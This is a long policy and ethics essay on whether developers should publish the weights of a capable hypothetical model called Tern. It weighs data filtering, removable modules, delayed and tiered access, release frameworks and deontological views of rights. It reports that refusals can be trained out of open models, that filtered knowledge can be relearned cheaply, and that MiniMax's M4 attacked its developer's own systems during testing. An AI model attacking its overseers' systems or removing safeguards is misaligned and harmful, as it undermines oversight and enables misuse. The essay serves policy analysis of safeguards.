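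Few critics deny that such people exist, but the economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, disputes the first premise. Many people warn that guns, germs and computer hacking allow ever smaller groups to do more damage, but Hanson has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law", and that policy based on very unlikely extremes may turn out badly. He is right to ask for the data, but records of past attacks provide little evidence of what people could do with a tool that did not exist at the time.

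Bostrom's paper gives only limited support to a single company's caution. He writes that one actor's caution would do "basically nothing" about a weapon that almost anyone could make, and he calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure" because other people can rediscover what one person suppresses. His general remedies are stronger global governance and policing good enough to intercept anyone who starts to prepare an attack. He imagines everybody wearing a camera and microphones around the neck, which is close to the future that Howard fears from attempts to control AI. He also suggests milder measures that would buy time. For example, a few closely monitored firms could synthesise DNA for customers, instead of everyone being able to buy a machine to do it. Hosted access to a model is a similar arrangement.

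### Safeguards after release

Nobody seriously disputes that releasing weights is irreversible, and the companies behind the July 2026 letter supporting open weights admit it. Safeguards and monitoring are more controversial.

Suppose the company tests Tern and finds that it refuses every request for help with a weapon. Seger and colleagues point out that this may not hold after publication, because other people can train the refusals out or train new abilities in. The company could test a version without refusals, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even this may understate the danger, since people keep improving a model after its release. If a hosted model proved more dangerous than its developer had thought, the developer could at least restrict it.

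Krikorian disputes the importance of the second premise, arguing that the people a closed company fears "were never customers" whom it could monitor. Hosted safeguards also fail sometimes, though Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass them before one succeeded. Still, a company has thousands of chances to notice someone who makes that many attempts on its servers, whereas a person with a downloaded copy can make them in private.

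### Attackers and defenders

If everyone has the same model, the people who develop vaccines and repair software have it too. In 2015, while helping to start OpenAI, Elon Musk said that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, quotes this view and gives reasons to doubt it.

That earlier paper is mainly about sharing code and research, and Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the near term. He worried most about the race to build much more advanced AI. If rivals are close behind, a leading developer that needs six more months to make its system safe may lose the lead to a less careful one. Publishing weights could similarly help rivals catch up, since they can study the weights and build on them.

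Bostrom also imagines that it becomes cheap to engineer a destructive microorganism while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. As more independent groups get the technology, it becomes more likely that one of them will release the organism by accident, in a war or for blackmail. Musk's remedy fails in this case because having many well-meaning laboratories does not offset the harm a malicious one could do.

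The assumption that open weights help attackers more than defenders is weaker for computer security than for biology. Seger and colleagues agree that publishing ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers. They expect the balance to shift toward attackers for capable models, partly because finding and fixing a model's flaws takes a lot of work. Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about power grids and waterworks, which may run old software for years because they cannot stop to update it or because its maker has gone out of business. They accept that frequently updated programs, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient. An open model could help a water company write a fix but would not make it easier to shut down the plant to install it. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a pathogen can multiply while researchers are still looking for a treatment.

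### Getting the benefits another way

Seger and colleagues examine three benefits that people expect from published weights: outside checks on the model, faster research and wider control over AI. They propose a substitute for each. Auditors and researchers could have special access to the model on the company's servers. Developers could organise secure collaborations with outsiders and let more people take part in decisions about what they build. Seger and colleagues admit that these substitutes have their own shortcomings.

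Hosted-access arrangements work best for checking the model. A laboratory that wants to know whether Tern misreads X-rays needs enough access to test it, and may not care who owns the computer it runs on. These arrangements do least to spread control, because a company that grants access can also withdraw it. Howard denies the fifth premise for this reason, and Stallman would reject it more completely, since he considers hosted access an injustice.

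The premise is easier to defend if developers withhold only a few models. People could still download less capable ones, so they would lose only the difference in capability between Tern and the best model with public weights. That difference may be small for translation or legal drafting but large for a research group looking for a new antibiotic, and some of the abilities the group would miss may be the ones that make Tern dangerous.

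### Ten developers and one release

If the company withholds Tern, another developer may publish a similar model the next month. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something like this because the knowledge needed to train a good model is already widespread. Supporters of withholding can use this to argue that developers should decide together whether to release such models. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg show that when any member of a group can act alone, even well-meaning members will act too often.

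Suppose that ten developers each have a model like Tern, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each developer considers the matter honestly and independently but has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging release to be safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 per cent. In general, if N developers each have a chance p of being wrong, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At the same error rate, it is 41 per cent for five developers and 88 per cent for twenty. To bring it down to 10 per cent for ten developers, each would have to be wrong only about 1 per cent of the time.

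The developer who most underestimates the danger of releasing weights decides for everyone. This resembles what economists call the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be someone who has overestimated what the item is worth.

The calculation assumes that developers care only about the common good, that a release is equally harmful whoever makes it, and that one release does all the damage. It also assumes that developers' errors are independent, which is doubtful because they read the same research and may use the same safety tests. If their errors were perfectly correlated, all ten would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken release would be only 10 per cent. In an intermediate case, where a flaw in a shared test leads all ten to err 5 per cent of the time and independent mistakes bring each developer's total chance of error to 10 per cent,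 the chance that at least one publishes is about 45 per cent.

Shared errors make a mistaken release less likely but also harder to prevent by consultation. If errors were independent, a majority vote would protect well against a mistaken release, because the chance that six or more of the ten are wrong is about one in 7,000. But if all ten trust the same faulty test, they will all vote the wrong way.

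Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which asks people in such situations to be less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, allow for the likelihood that they are the most optimistic member of the group, or defer to a vote or an institution. In one version of the model, a person in a group of four should act only if the estimated benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. In 1974, American microbiologists similarly paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on guidelines the next year. Deferring to national law is less reliable, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest. This is a serious weakness for model weights, since the most widely used open models come from China.

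One objection is that progress often depends on people who defy their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of such defiance better than the failures, and that a vote might include everyone affected, who might have sided with Ellsberg. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that people tend to cite the unilateralist's curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting.

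The same arithmetic counts against giving many bodies a veto. If publication required the consent of ten regulators, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a harmless model, they would block it 65 per cent of the time. A company with a commercial reason to keep its weights private may also need no further encouragement to be cautious. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle would make matters worse where people are already too reluctant to act.

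### Anthropic's position in July 2026

In a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The statement followed reports that American officials might bar US companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

Amodei thinks that published weights may be riskier than closed models because they are hard to safeguard or monitor and impossible to withdraw. But he sees no point in barring American businesses from using published weights, since cyberattacks and biological attacks are unlikely to come from legitimate American businesses. If a bank in Ohio stopped using a Chinese model to summarise documents, a terrorist could still download the same model. He adds that such a ban would protect American AI companies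 from competition, which he says was never his goal.

He is more afraid that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, a danger that hardly depends on whether that government publishes the weights. He therefore wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. To deal with misuse, he wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, covering cyberattacks, biology and whether the model behaves as intended. He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups. Testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might agree to it because biological attacks threaten China too.

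Amodei accepts much of the July letter's case about competition and customers' control. He disagrees that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, he worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. Regulators authorised the first of these vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, but producing and delivering enough for the world took much longer.

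Amodei wants rigorous testing to settle such questions. Tests can measure what a model helps people do but not how fast governments would respond to a real epidemic, so part of his worry would remain a matter of judgement. He does not say what should happen when a model fails. If a closed model can pass because of safeguards that an open one cannot keep, a rule that treats both alike would still block more open models than closed ones. He hopes that better methods will make open models safer, and mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable parts.

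### Whether the reasoning would close everything

The case for withholding weights concerns models that would give real help with mass killing. If any help at all were enough, critics could object that the same argument would justify closing libraries and withholding every model trained on any chemistry. A chemistry textbook might help a poisoner, and its publisher cannot monitor readers or recall every copy. But the argument does not cover the textbook, because one more adds almost nothing to what the others already provide.

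Hendrycks and colleagues also limit the argument to technology that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They think technology that favours defenders should spread widely, even if it has military uses. They accept that open weights have clear benefits and can help safety research. They want developers to weigh the risks and benefits of each release, and reject an "ideological commitment that weights should always be public". Even Stallman does not quite hold that view, since he accepts that developers may keep programs private.

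One proposed limit is an international agreement against publishing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. Its proponents consider the public release of such weights a potentially far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make biological weapons. Which models the agreement covered would depend heavily on how governments defined the limit. Some models had already passed it when the proposal appeared if beating experts on written tests was enough, but perhaps none had if a model had to guide a beginner through the laboratory work.

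The concern that this argument would restrict too many models grows stronger with time. A model that fits on a phone may one day be as capable as today's largest ones. If defences have not improved by then, the argument will apply to small models too, and the public would lose much more if they were withheld, because most people who download models choose small ones. Seger and colleagues expect some models to be too risky to publish, at least at first, but these may become safe to publish later if society grows more resilient and safeguards improve. Hendrycks and colleagues also see withholding as a way to gain time for other measures, such as stockpiling protective equipment. If governments do not use that time, temporary restrictions could easily become permanent.

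### The argument and its authors' interests

Whether the argument's premises are true does not depend on who profits from it. Some critics dismiss it as a defence of Anthropic's business, because the company would profit if its rivals stopped publishing capable models. But the premise that nobody can undo a release would hold even if every closed company went bankrupt. The argument also predates Anthropic. Bostrom published his paper on openness four years before the company existed, with European public funding, although he thanked the three founders of the AI company DeepMind for their comments.

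Amodei's proposals serve Anthropic's interests to different degrees. Controls on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and a large company can afford mandatory tests more easily than a small one. But if he is right that a ban on Chinese models would reduce competition, his opposition to it goes against the company's commercial interest.

An author's interests matter most when readers can't check the author's claims. Anyone with modest equipment can confirm that retraining a small open model can remove its refusals. But hardly anyone outside a company can check its report that an unreleased model helps with biological weapons, because the details might be dangerous to publish. A company that withholds its weights might exaggerate the danger to justify doing so, while one that publishes them might play it down. Their reports would be more believable if the testers didn't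 depend on either company for money or access.

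## Releases with dangerous knowledge removed, delayed releases and supervised access

A company worried about Tern can remove the dangerous knowledge and publish what is left, publish the whole model later, or let approved people use it under supervision. These measures fall between publishing the full weights immediately and withholding them permanently. Their supporters mostly accept that open weights do a lot of good and that a few models could help with mass killing. They have to show that a measure removes enough of the danger to justify the loss of freedom.

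### Filtering the training data

Teaching a finished model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights, and further training can often bring it back out. Developers filter training data to avoid this problem, so that the model never learns the dangerous material. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls the methods for protecting open-weight models immature but cites evidence that filtering is more robust than the alternatives.

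Most of that evidence comes from one experiment. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter first searched every document for terms typical of dangerous biology. About 92 per cent passed this check and went into the training data. A small AI model, trained on examples labelled by experts, then checked the rest and removed those it classified as too close to the subject. A stricter version skipped the second step and removed every flagged document, between 8 and 9 per cent of the total. The two-step filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing that training took.

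The team measured the result with multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to weapons. The standard set was easy to game, because anyone who always picked the longest answer would score 46 per cent. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that did not show the options together. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside biology.

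The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The protection lasted for up to 10,000 steps of further training, or about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The team also fine-tuned the models on unrelated encyclopaedia text. This quickly disabled a rival safeguard, but the filtered models still lacked the biology. A hospital that adapts a filtered model to its own records is therefore unlikely to undo the protection by accident.

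These were small models that could not compete with other open models of their size, and answering questions about biology is very different from making a weapon. The filtered models also answered well when the team gave them a passage that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves. That is only partly reassuring, because people value language models for explaining papers as well as recalling them. A second safeguard made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of safeguards the team tried withstood every attack.

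Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It is effective for specialised facts that appear in few documents, but has done little to stop models from producing offensive text. It is poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks, because attackers want the same coding skill that customers pay for. Bengio and colleagues also note this conflict.

### How long the ignorance lasts

Three hundred million tokens is not much training data, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to retrain a model for a hundred steps could probably continue for thousands more at little extra cost. They expected suitable text to be scarcer than computing power. The fairly harmless documents and questions they used had cost over 200,000 dollars to produce, and material that taught weapon-making would be harder to assemble.

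In a later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost even less, under 100 dollars of computing, if the attacker already had the text. Their own experiment used protein language models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids in proteins much as a chatbot learns from words. Developers usually publish the weights of such models. The team removed all viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others, and this effect was stronger in larger models. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, at a cost of no more than about 80 dollars even for the largest model.

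Most of the relevant protein data, unlike texts that teach weapon-making, is already public, so an attacker could easily find it. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that governments or developers may also need to control access to dangerous data. Their results offer some support for such controls, since learning about some families of viruses did not teach the models about another. However, they tested how well the models predict proteins, and nobody has yet worked out how such scores relate to the ability to cause harm.

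Other researchers are trying to make relearning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical papers and, at intervals, trained the model to become worse at predicting them. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If that ratio held for Tern, relearning that cost 100 dollars would instead cost 2,000, which would still not stop a serious group.

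It is also unclear why filtered models resist retraining. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that missing knowledge is only part of the explanation. The paper reports that rewriting the weights of *Deep Ignorance* models in a mathematically equivalent form left each model's answers unchanged but changed which model relearned faster. A developer therefore cannot assume that a thoroughly filtered model will be hard to retrain, and has to test it.

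A filtered Tern would be of little use to a novice who downloads it and asks for help with a pathogen, but it would barely slow a group that included a programmer and a biologist. Such a group could also share its retrained copy, which the novice could then use. Filtering therefore reduces danger most when few people have both the skill to restore the knowledge and a reason to share it.

### Modules that a developer can remove

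Filtering leaves a developer with one model, which lacks the dangerous knowledge. If the company also wants a version of Tern with that knowledge for trusted laboratories, it has to train a second model, which few companies would do at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to get both from a single training run. Most of them work at AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic.

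One method adds a small module to the main network for each sensitive subject. When a virology paper appears in training, the program switches on the virology module and always adjusts it, but adjusts the main network only some of the time. General text trains the main network, occasionally with a random module switched on so that the network learns to work with or without it. Knowledge of virology therefore collects mostly in the virology module. The developer can delete that module before publishing the weights, or keep the model on its own servers and switch the module on for particular customers.

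Roland and colleagues tried this on a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The model performed nearly as well as five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the training compute. It beat filtering when half of the training texts had no topic label. With the modules removed, it did as well on the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model about 60 per cent of the way through its training, compared with 85 per cent for filtering. That is a useful advantage, since nobody can label trillions of words perfectly. The 60 per cent figure overstates how much specialist knowledge remains, because much of what helps a small model predict a virology paper is ordinary English.

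The separation improved as the models grew, up to 5 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is more than 500 times larger, and the method might work differently at that size or after the training that turns a model into a chatbot. The team also tested resistance only mildly, retraining the models on about half a million tokens, a tiny fraction of what O'Brien's team used. The team expects a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge.

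Two further papers suggest that separating dangerous knowledge from other knowledge is difficult. *Pristine Models* (2026) reports that image generators don't separate unsafe knowledge well unless the training method forces them to. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to move dangerous knowledge into removable parts after training, which would suit a company that has already built its Tern. But the paper starts from the observation that dangerous and academic knowledge share the same weights.

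The Chinese company MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public release of its best model, M4, according to Ma (2026) in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. During testing, M4 had broken published encryption schemes and attacked MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax will supply the restricted abilities separately to a limited set of Chinese research institutions.

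### What scientists lose

A filter removes knowledge for everyone who downloads the model, including people who need it to prevent epidemics. A virologist who studies how bird flu adapts to mammals needs the very knowledge the filter is meant to remove. If a fact is useful for making both vaccines and weapons, a filter cannot remove it for only one of those uses. The tests in *Deep Ignorance* showed no loss outside biology, but that result does not address what biologists lose.

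Better filters can reduce the loss. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a useful paper may contain only a few unwanted passages. The experiment with protein models also suggests that the damage can be narrow. Removing viral proteins hardly affected performance on other proteins, so a cancer researcher might never notice the difference.

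The virologist can also restore the missing knowledge by giving the model the relevant papers or training it further. This is the main difference between filtering and a licence that forbids such work, and it is why Stallman's principles seem to permit filtering. Restoring the knowledge is easier for a specialist than for a novice, because the specialist knows which papers matter and probably has them already. But this reply works only while the knowledge is fairly easy to restore. If researchers find a way to make retraining cost millions, they will shut out university laboratories well before they shut out a state weapons programme.

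A third reply is that trusted scientists could be given the knowledge separately. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect its hosted model to a restricted library for approved users, and removable modules would serve the same purpose. The virologist would get a better tool than a filtered model, but would have to apply for it and would lose it if the company withdrew access.

### Releasing the weights later

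Delayed release restricts freedom the least in the long run, because everyone eventually gets the complete model. The developer waits until closed models have been ahead for some time, or until people have prepared for what the model can do. Until then, the public may have hosted access. Stallman considers such access unjust, but here it would be replaced by a full release on a known date.

In August 2026, Z.AI delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, a model trained to find security flaws, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners got access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When Z.AI announced the model, it also published a register of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. After the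 delay, it released the weights under the MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this release with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to stay registered while they use the models best at exploiting flaws.

The reasoning for delaying a release is sound for computer security. Security researchers already give software makers time to fix a flaw before announcing it, and the same practice should apply on a larger scale to a model that can find thousands of flaws. Two weeks is enough time to fix a web browser, but not to update the old software in a waterworks.

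A rule requiring open models to stay some months behind closed ones would have a limited effect, because most already do. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from the previous December and matched one from February at cyberattacks. A six-month rule would therefore have delayed GLM-5.2 by a couple of months at most. Such a rule would also be based only on a model's distance from the leading one, and a model six months behind can still be dangerous.

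Delaying a release helps much less in biology. No one can make people immune to a new pathogen in a fortnight, and scientists cannot make a vaccine against a pathogen that does not exist yet. Defence would take years even in the best case, as Anthropic warned in July. Suppose publishing Tern would add a one-in-1,000 chance each year that someone starts an epidemic. A six-month delay would avoid a one-in-2,000 chance, once, and then the full yearly risk would begin unless something had changed in the meantime.

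During a delay, companies that make DNA to order could start checking every sequence for dangerous genes, and governments could stockpile protective equipment. Both measures take years and depend on people other than the developer, so in biology it makes more sense to tie a release to particular defences than to a date. Users may then wait indefinitely, because a government that does nothing about DNA orders would keep the model closed without deciding to.

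Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* takes this conditional approach. The company publishes weights and also sells hosted fine-tuning, so it would earn money from some of the stages it recommends. It would first let selected defenders use a new model, then let vetted defenders fine-tune it on the company's servers, then give the public monitored access before any release of the weights. At each stage the company would choose the most open option the evidence supports, and it might never release the weights. The company admits that it hasn't yet decided what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next.

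### Vetted users and tiers

Some people would never publish the most dangerous models but would let more people use them under supervision. This is usually called structured access, a name Shevlane gave it in 2022. The developer lets people use a model through an interface it controls. Ordinary hosted access is a loose form of this. In a stricter form, the developer checks who the users are and gives dangerous abilities only to those with a good reason to have them.

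Toh and Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation turn the idea into a system for all AI models in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The first tier, for learning, contains deliberately limited models that anyone may download anonymously. The second serves research and business, with identity checks that tighten as models become more capable. The third contains the most powerful models, which only vetted organisations may use. Every use is recorded, and the weights are not public. A model's tier depends on its capability, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences are in its field, and its purpose and safety record. If these factors indicate different tiers, the highest applies.

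That last rule is too broad. It puts any model that its developer offers for operational use in aviation or finance in the third tier, whatever its ability. A small open-weight model for airline maintenance crews would have to come off the internet, even though it could not help anyone kill thousands of people. Tern's capability alone would put it in the third tier, and schoolchildren would get a weaker tutor from the first tier.

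Supervised access removes more of the danger than filtering or delay, since an attacker never holds a copy and the developer can notice suspicious requests. It also restricts users' freedom the most. The FSF's freedom 0 includes running a program without telling its developer, but under supervised access users have to explain who they are and what they want the model for. Access is also unequal. A large university has an office that can fill in the forms, while a doctor in a small clinic abroad may not qualify. MiniMax's restricted abilities are available only to institutions in China, so a virologist in Nairobi could not use them.

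The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests a compromise in which verified users could download some weights for approved purposes. These users would regain privacy and control over their own copies. But if 500 laboratories each had a copy of Tern, one careless employee at any of them could make it public for good. The compromise is therefore safe only with a small number of users whose computers are as secure as the developer's.

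### Research and audits without the weights

An auditor with hosted access can question Tern at length and, if the company offers hosted fine-tuning, see how training on new data changes the model. But the auditor cannot inspect the model's internals, so it is hard to tell whether Tern lacks some dangerous knowledge or just does not reveal it. The auditor must also trust the company about which version is running.

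Auditors' access to a model matters most before an open release. Tse and colleagues point out that testing a model by questioning it gives only a lower bound on the harm it could do, because someone with the weights could alter it. They conclude that auditors of a model intended for release need access to its weights and internal calculations. According to Thinking Machines, safety researchers know how shallow models' refusals are only because they could study open weights directly.

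Neither purpose requires that everyone have the weights. A company can let auditors work on its premises or on secure computers, with the same access as its own staff. But the company then chooses who examines the model, and a researcher who publishes an embarrassing result may lose access. When the weights are published, anyone can study the model without permission and repeat someone else's experiment years later. An independent body could choose the researchers instead, which would deal with the favouritism but still exclude most of the people who might find something.

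### Frameworks for deciding on a release

Several groups have proposed procedures for deciding which models to publish. The most detailed is the framework by Tse and colleagues, which sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model in full, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and must suspend the release of a red one. The danger levels come from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Under Tse and colleagues' framework, developers should apply these levels more strictly to open weights, because they cannot make up for a mistake with later controls. They should also consider who might use the model and how well society could cope, so a model that is red today could become green once governments have better defences.

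*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, would allow a release only if the developer provides credible evidence that the risks can be managed. It objects that one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous, and calls for safety institutes and other experts to define common thresholds.

| Framework | Who sets the threshold | Tests before release | If the model fails |
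|---|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | The developer, guided by published danger levels | Attempts to remove safeguards, audits with the weights, comparison with existing tools | Staged or restricted release, or suspension until a new evaluation |
| Thinking Machines | The company | Its own tests, outside testers, a version retrained to stop refusing | Access stays at an earlier stage |
| Toh and Jain | Preferably an independent body | Tests of dangerous abilities and of whether safeguards survive retraining | Narrower access or a higher tier |
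| Özcan and colleagues | Safety institutes and other standard-setters | A rigorous risk assessment | Weights withheld, or released under restrictions |

Leaving the decision to the developer is practical, because the developer has the model and the staff to test it. But it also means that a company that has spent heavily on Tern must judge whether it may use Tern as planned. Z.AI helped write the framework that cites Z.AI's GLM-5.3 release as an example. An independent body would be more credible, but it would need the power to stop a release. Zhang observes that governments recognise restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards, yet have no clear procedure for doing it.

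Before Thinking Machines released two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, it trained versions that complied with harmful requests and compared them with other open models. These versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than the other models did, so the company released the weights. This is a reasonable test for a model that is not among the most capable, but each new release raises the baseline for the next one. If every developer accepts a slight increase in danger, the total increase can become large even though no single release looks reckless. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the accumulated danger.

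Requiring proof of safety has the opposite weakness. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told the Canadian parliament that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If applied strictly, the condition set by Özcan and colleagues might therefore keep every very capable model closed, but a looser reading would let a developer run a few tests, find nothing and call that evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends largely on how hard the testers tried to find problems, which is why three of the four frameworks in the table have them attack the safeguards.

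Even after a good test, a developer must still decide how to act on the result. In August 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how well the model could help with biological work. The larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge. According to Zhang, OpenAI concluded in its report that the release could add biological capabilities that were not already available, and the company published the weights.

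## Whether a freedom may give way to prevent mass deaths

People who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about whether to publish it. An imaginary case separates this moral dispute from the factual one. Suppose the company knows that releasing Tern's weights would give millions of people a tutor and research assistant under their own control. It also knows there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody would use a copy to kill about 10,000 people, which nobody could do without Tern.

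Someone who judges acts only by their results would weigh the benefits against 6,000 expected deaths (10,000 multiplied by 0.6) and probably withhold the weights. Stallman thinks users deserve their freedoms even when a nonfree program would do more for them, so he might support release even if the expected harms outweighed the benefits, depending on how much harm justifies overriding a right.

### Three views of a right

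On the absolute view, no amount of harm justifies violating a right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* says that absolutists accept that doing right sometimes has tragic results, and that Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". But according to the encyclopedia's *Freedom of Speech*, no philosopher in the debate would protect every communication, which would mean protecting threats, bribes and telling a murderer where the victim is.

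An absolute right to software freedom is less alarming than it sounds, because the company could still keep Tern private. The right would forbid it to restrict Tern's users, but the free-software movement doesn't require developers to release their programs. Such a right would lead to deaths mainly if the weights were already public and a state could still stop most people from running them.

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross thought that a duty can be real and still be outweighed by a stronger one. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. He would break the promise. He calls the duty to keep it a prima facie duty, meaning one that decides what a person should do unless another duty is more pressing. Rights that correspond to such duties are defeasible. Ross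 thinks the promise should be broken only if the good this would do is very great and the promise comparatively trivial, not whenever breaking it would do slightly more good.

Ross also considered the duty not to harm people stricter than the duty to benefit them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he allowed harm for the sake of a benefit only if the benefit was far greater. He offered no formula for weighing duties, and compared the final judgement to deciding how beautiful a poem is, which nobody can deduce from a list of its merits and defects. His account matches how people make hard decisions, but it gives a company little guidance.

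Deontology is the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Threshold deontologists believe these prohibitions hold only until the harm they would allow is great enough, after which the results determine what is right. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) describes the legal philosopher Michael Moore's version, in which a person may not torture someone innocent to save two or three others, but torture becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if it would save enough people.

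The standard objection is that any threshold is arbitrary, with no reason to choose 1,000 lives over 900 or 2,000. Alexander has also pointed out that if the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, someone might be allowed to endanger one more person to reach it, so that the torture could save everybody. Model releases raise a similar problem. If the threshold is 1,000 expected deaths, two releases expected to cause 600 deaths each are protected when judged separately, but a regulator who judged them together would stop both.

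Defenders of thresholds can reply that many real differences have vague boundaries. Nobody can name the day a child becomes able to consent to surgery, yet a four-year-old cannot and a thirty-year-old can. The law picks an age because doctors need one. Likewise, a vague threshold still separates a model that helps with petty fraud from one that helps start a pandemic. This answers the charge that thresholds are meaningless, but companies near the boundary will be tempted to describe their models as just below it.

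Some deontologists lower the threshold when the wrong is smaller. Refusing someone a file is a much smaller wrong than torturing them, so on this version preventing far fewer deaths would justify it. Critics respond that a sliding threshold amounts to weighing consequences. The company is permitted to publish Tern but has no duty to, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that permissions may also plausibly give way when using them would have awful results. A developer who insists on publishing when thousands would die as a result has a weaker case than a person who refuses to torture.

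### The three grounds for software freedom

Stallman's appeal to the good of society is the easiest of his grounds to override. In *Why Software Should Be Free*, he calls for a cost-benefit analysis for society that counts individual freedom as well as material goods. He concludes that restricting a program can only do harm, but he assumes from the start that it is desirable for the program to exist and be available. In a footnote, he concedes that most of his argument does not apply to programs that people might think should not be available at all, such as a database of personal information that the software company Lotus withdrew after public protest. If releasing Tern would do more harm than good, this ground gives no reason to release it, so it does not conflict with preventing the deaths.

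He also argues there against hosting a dangerous program. He writes that an owner will not make a destructive program completely unavailable, even though its critics would want that. This was a good argument when owners sold copies, but a company that hosts Tern can let the public use most of its abilities while blocking some. Lotus could not do that once customers had the disks.

Solidarity is somewhat harder to override. Stallman's argument is about sharing with friends and neighbours, but the people Tern might kill are neighbours too. Someone who owes solidarity to everybody cannot treat it as an absolute duty to share with whoever asks, because here sharing conflicts with the duty to the victims. Ross would put not causing harm first. Solidarity is also a better reason to give a copy to a trusted friend than to publish the weights, which gives copies to strangers.

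Among the reasons for software freedom, users' control over their own computing is the hardest to override, because each user has a separate claim to it. A teacher who runs Tern at home has hurt nobody, and she does not lose her claim to control her own computer when a stranger commits a crime. Philosophers who write about proportionality distinguish the burdens a restriction places on wrongdoers, who are liable to bear them, from the burdens it places on everyone else. The teacher belongs to the second group, so the state needs a much better reason to restrict her than to restrict a poisoner. An absolutist would never allow the state to restrict her, while Ross and the threshold deontologists could allow it, but only to prevent something as bad as the imagined attack.

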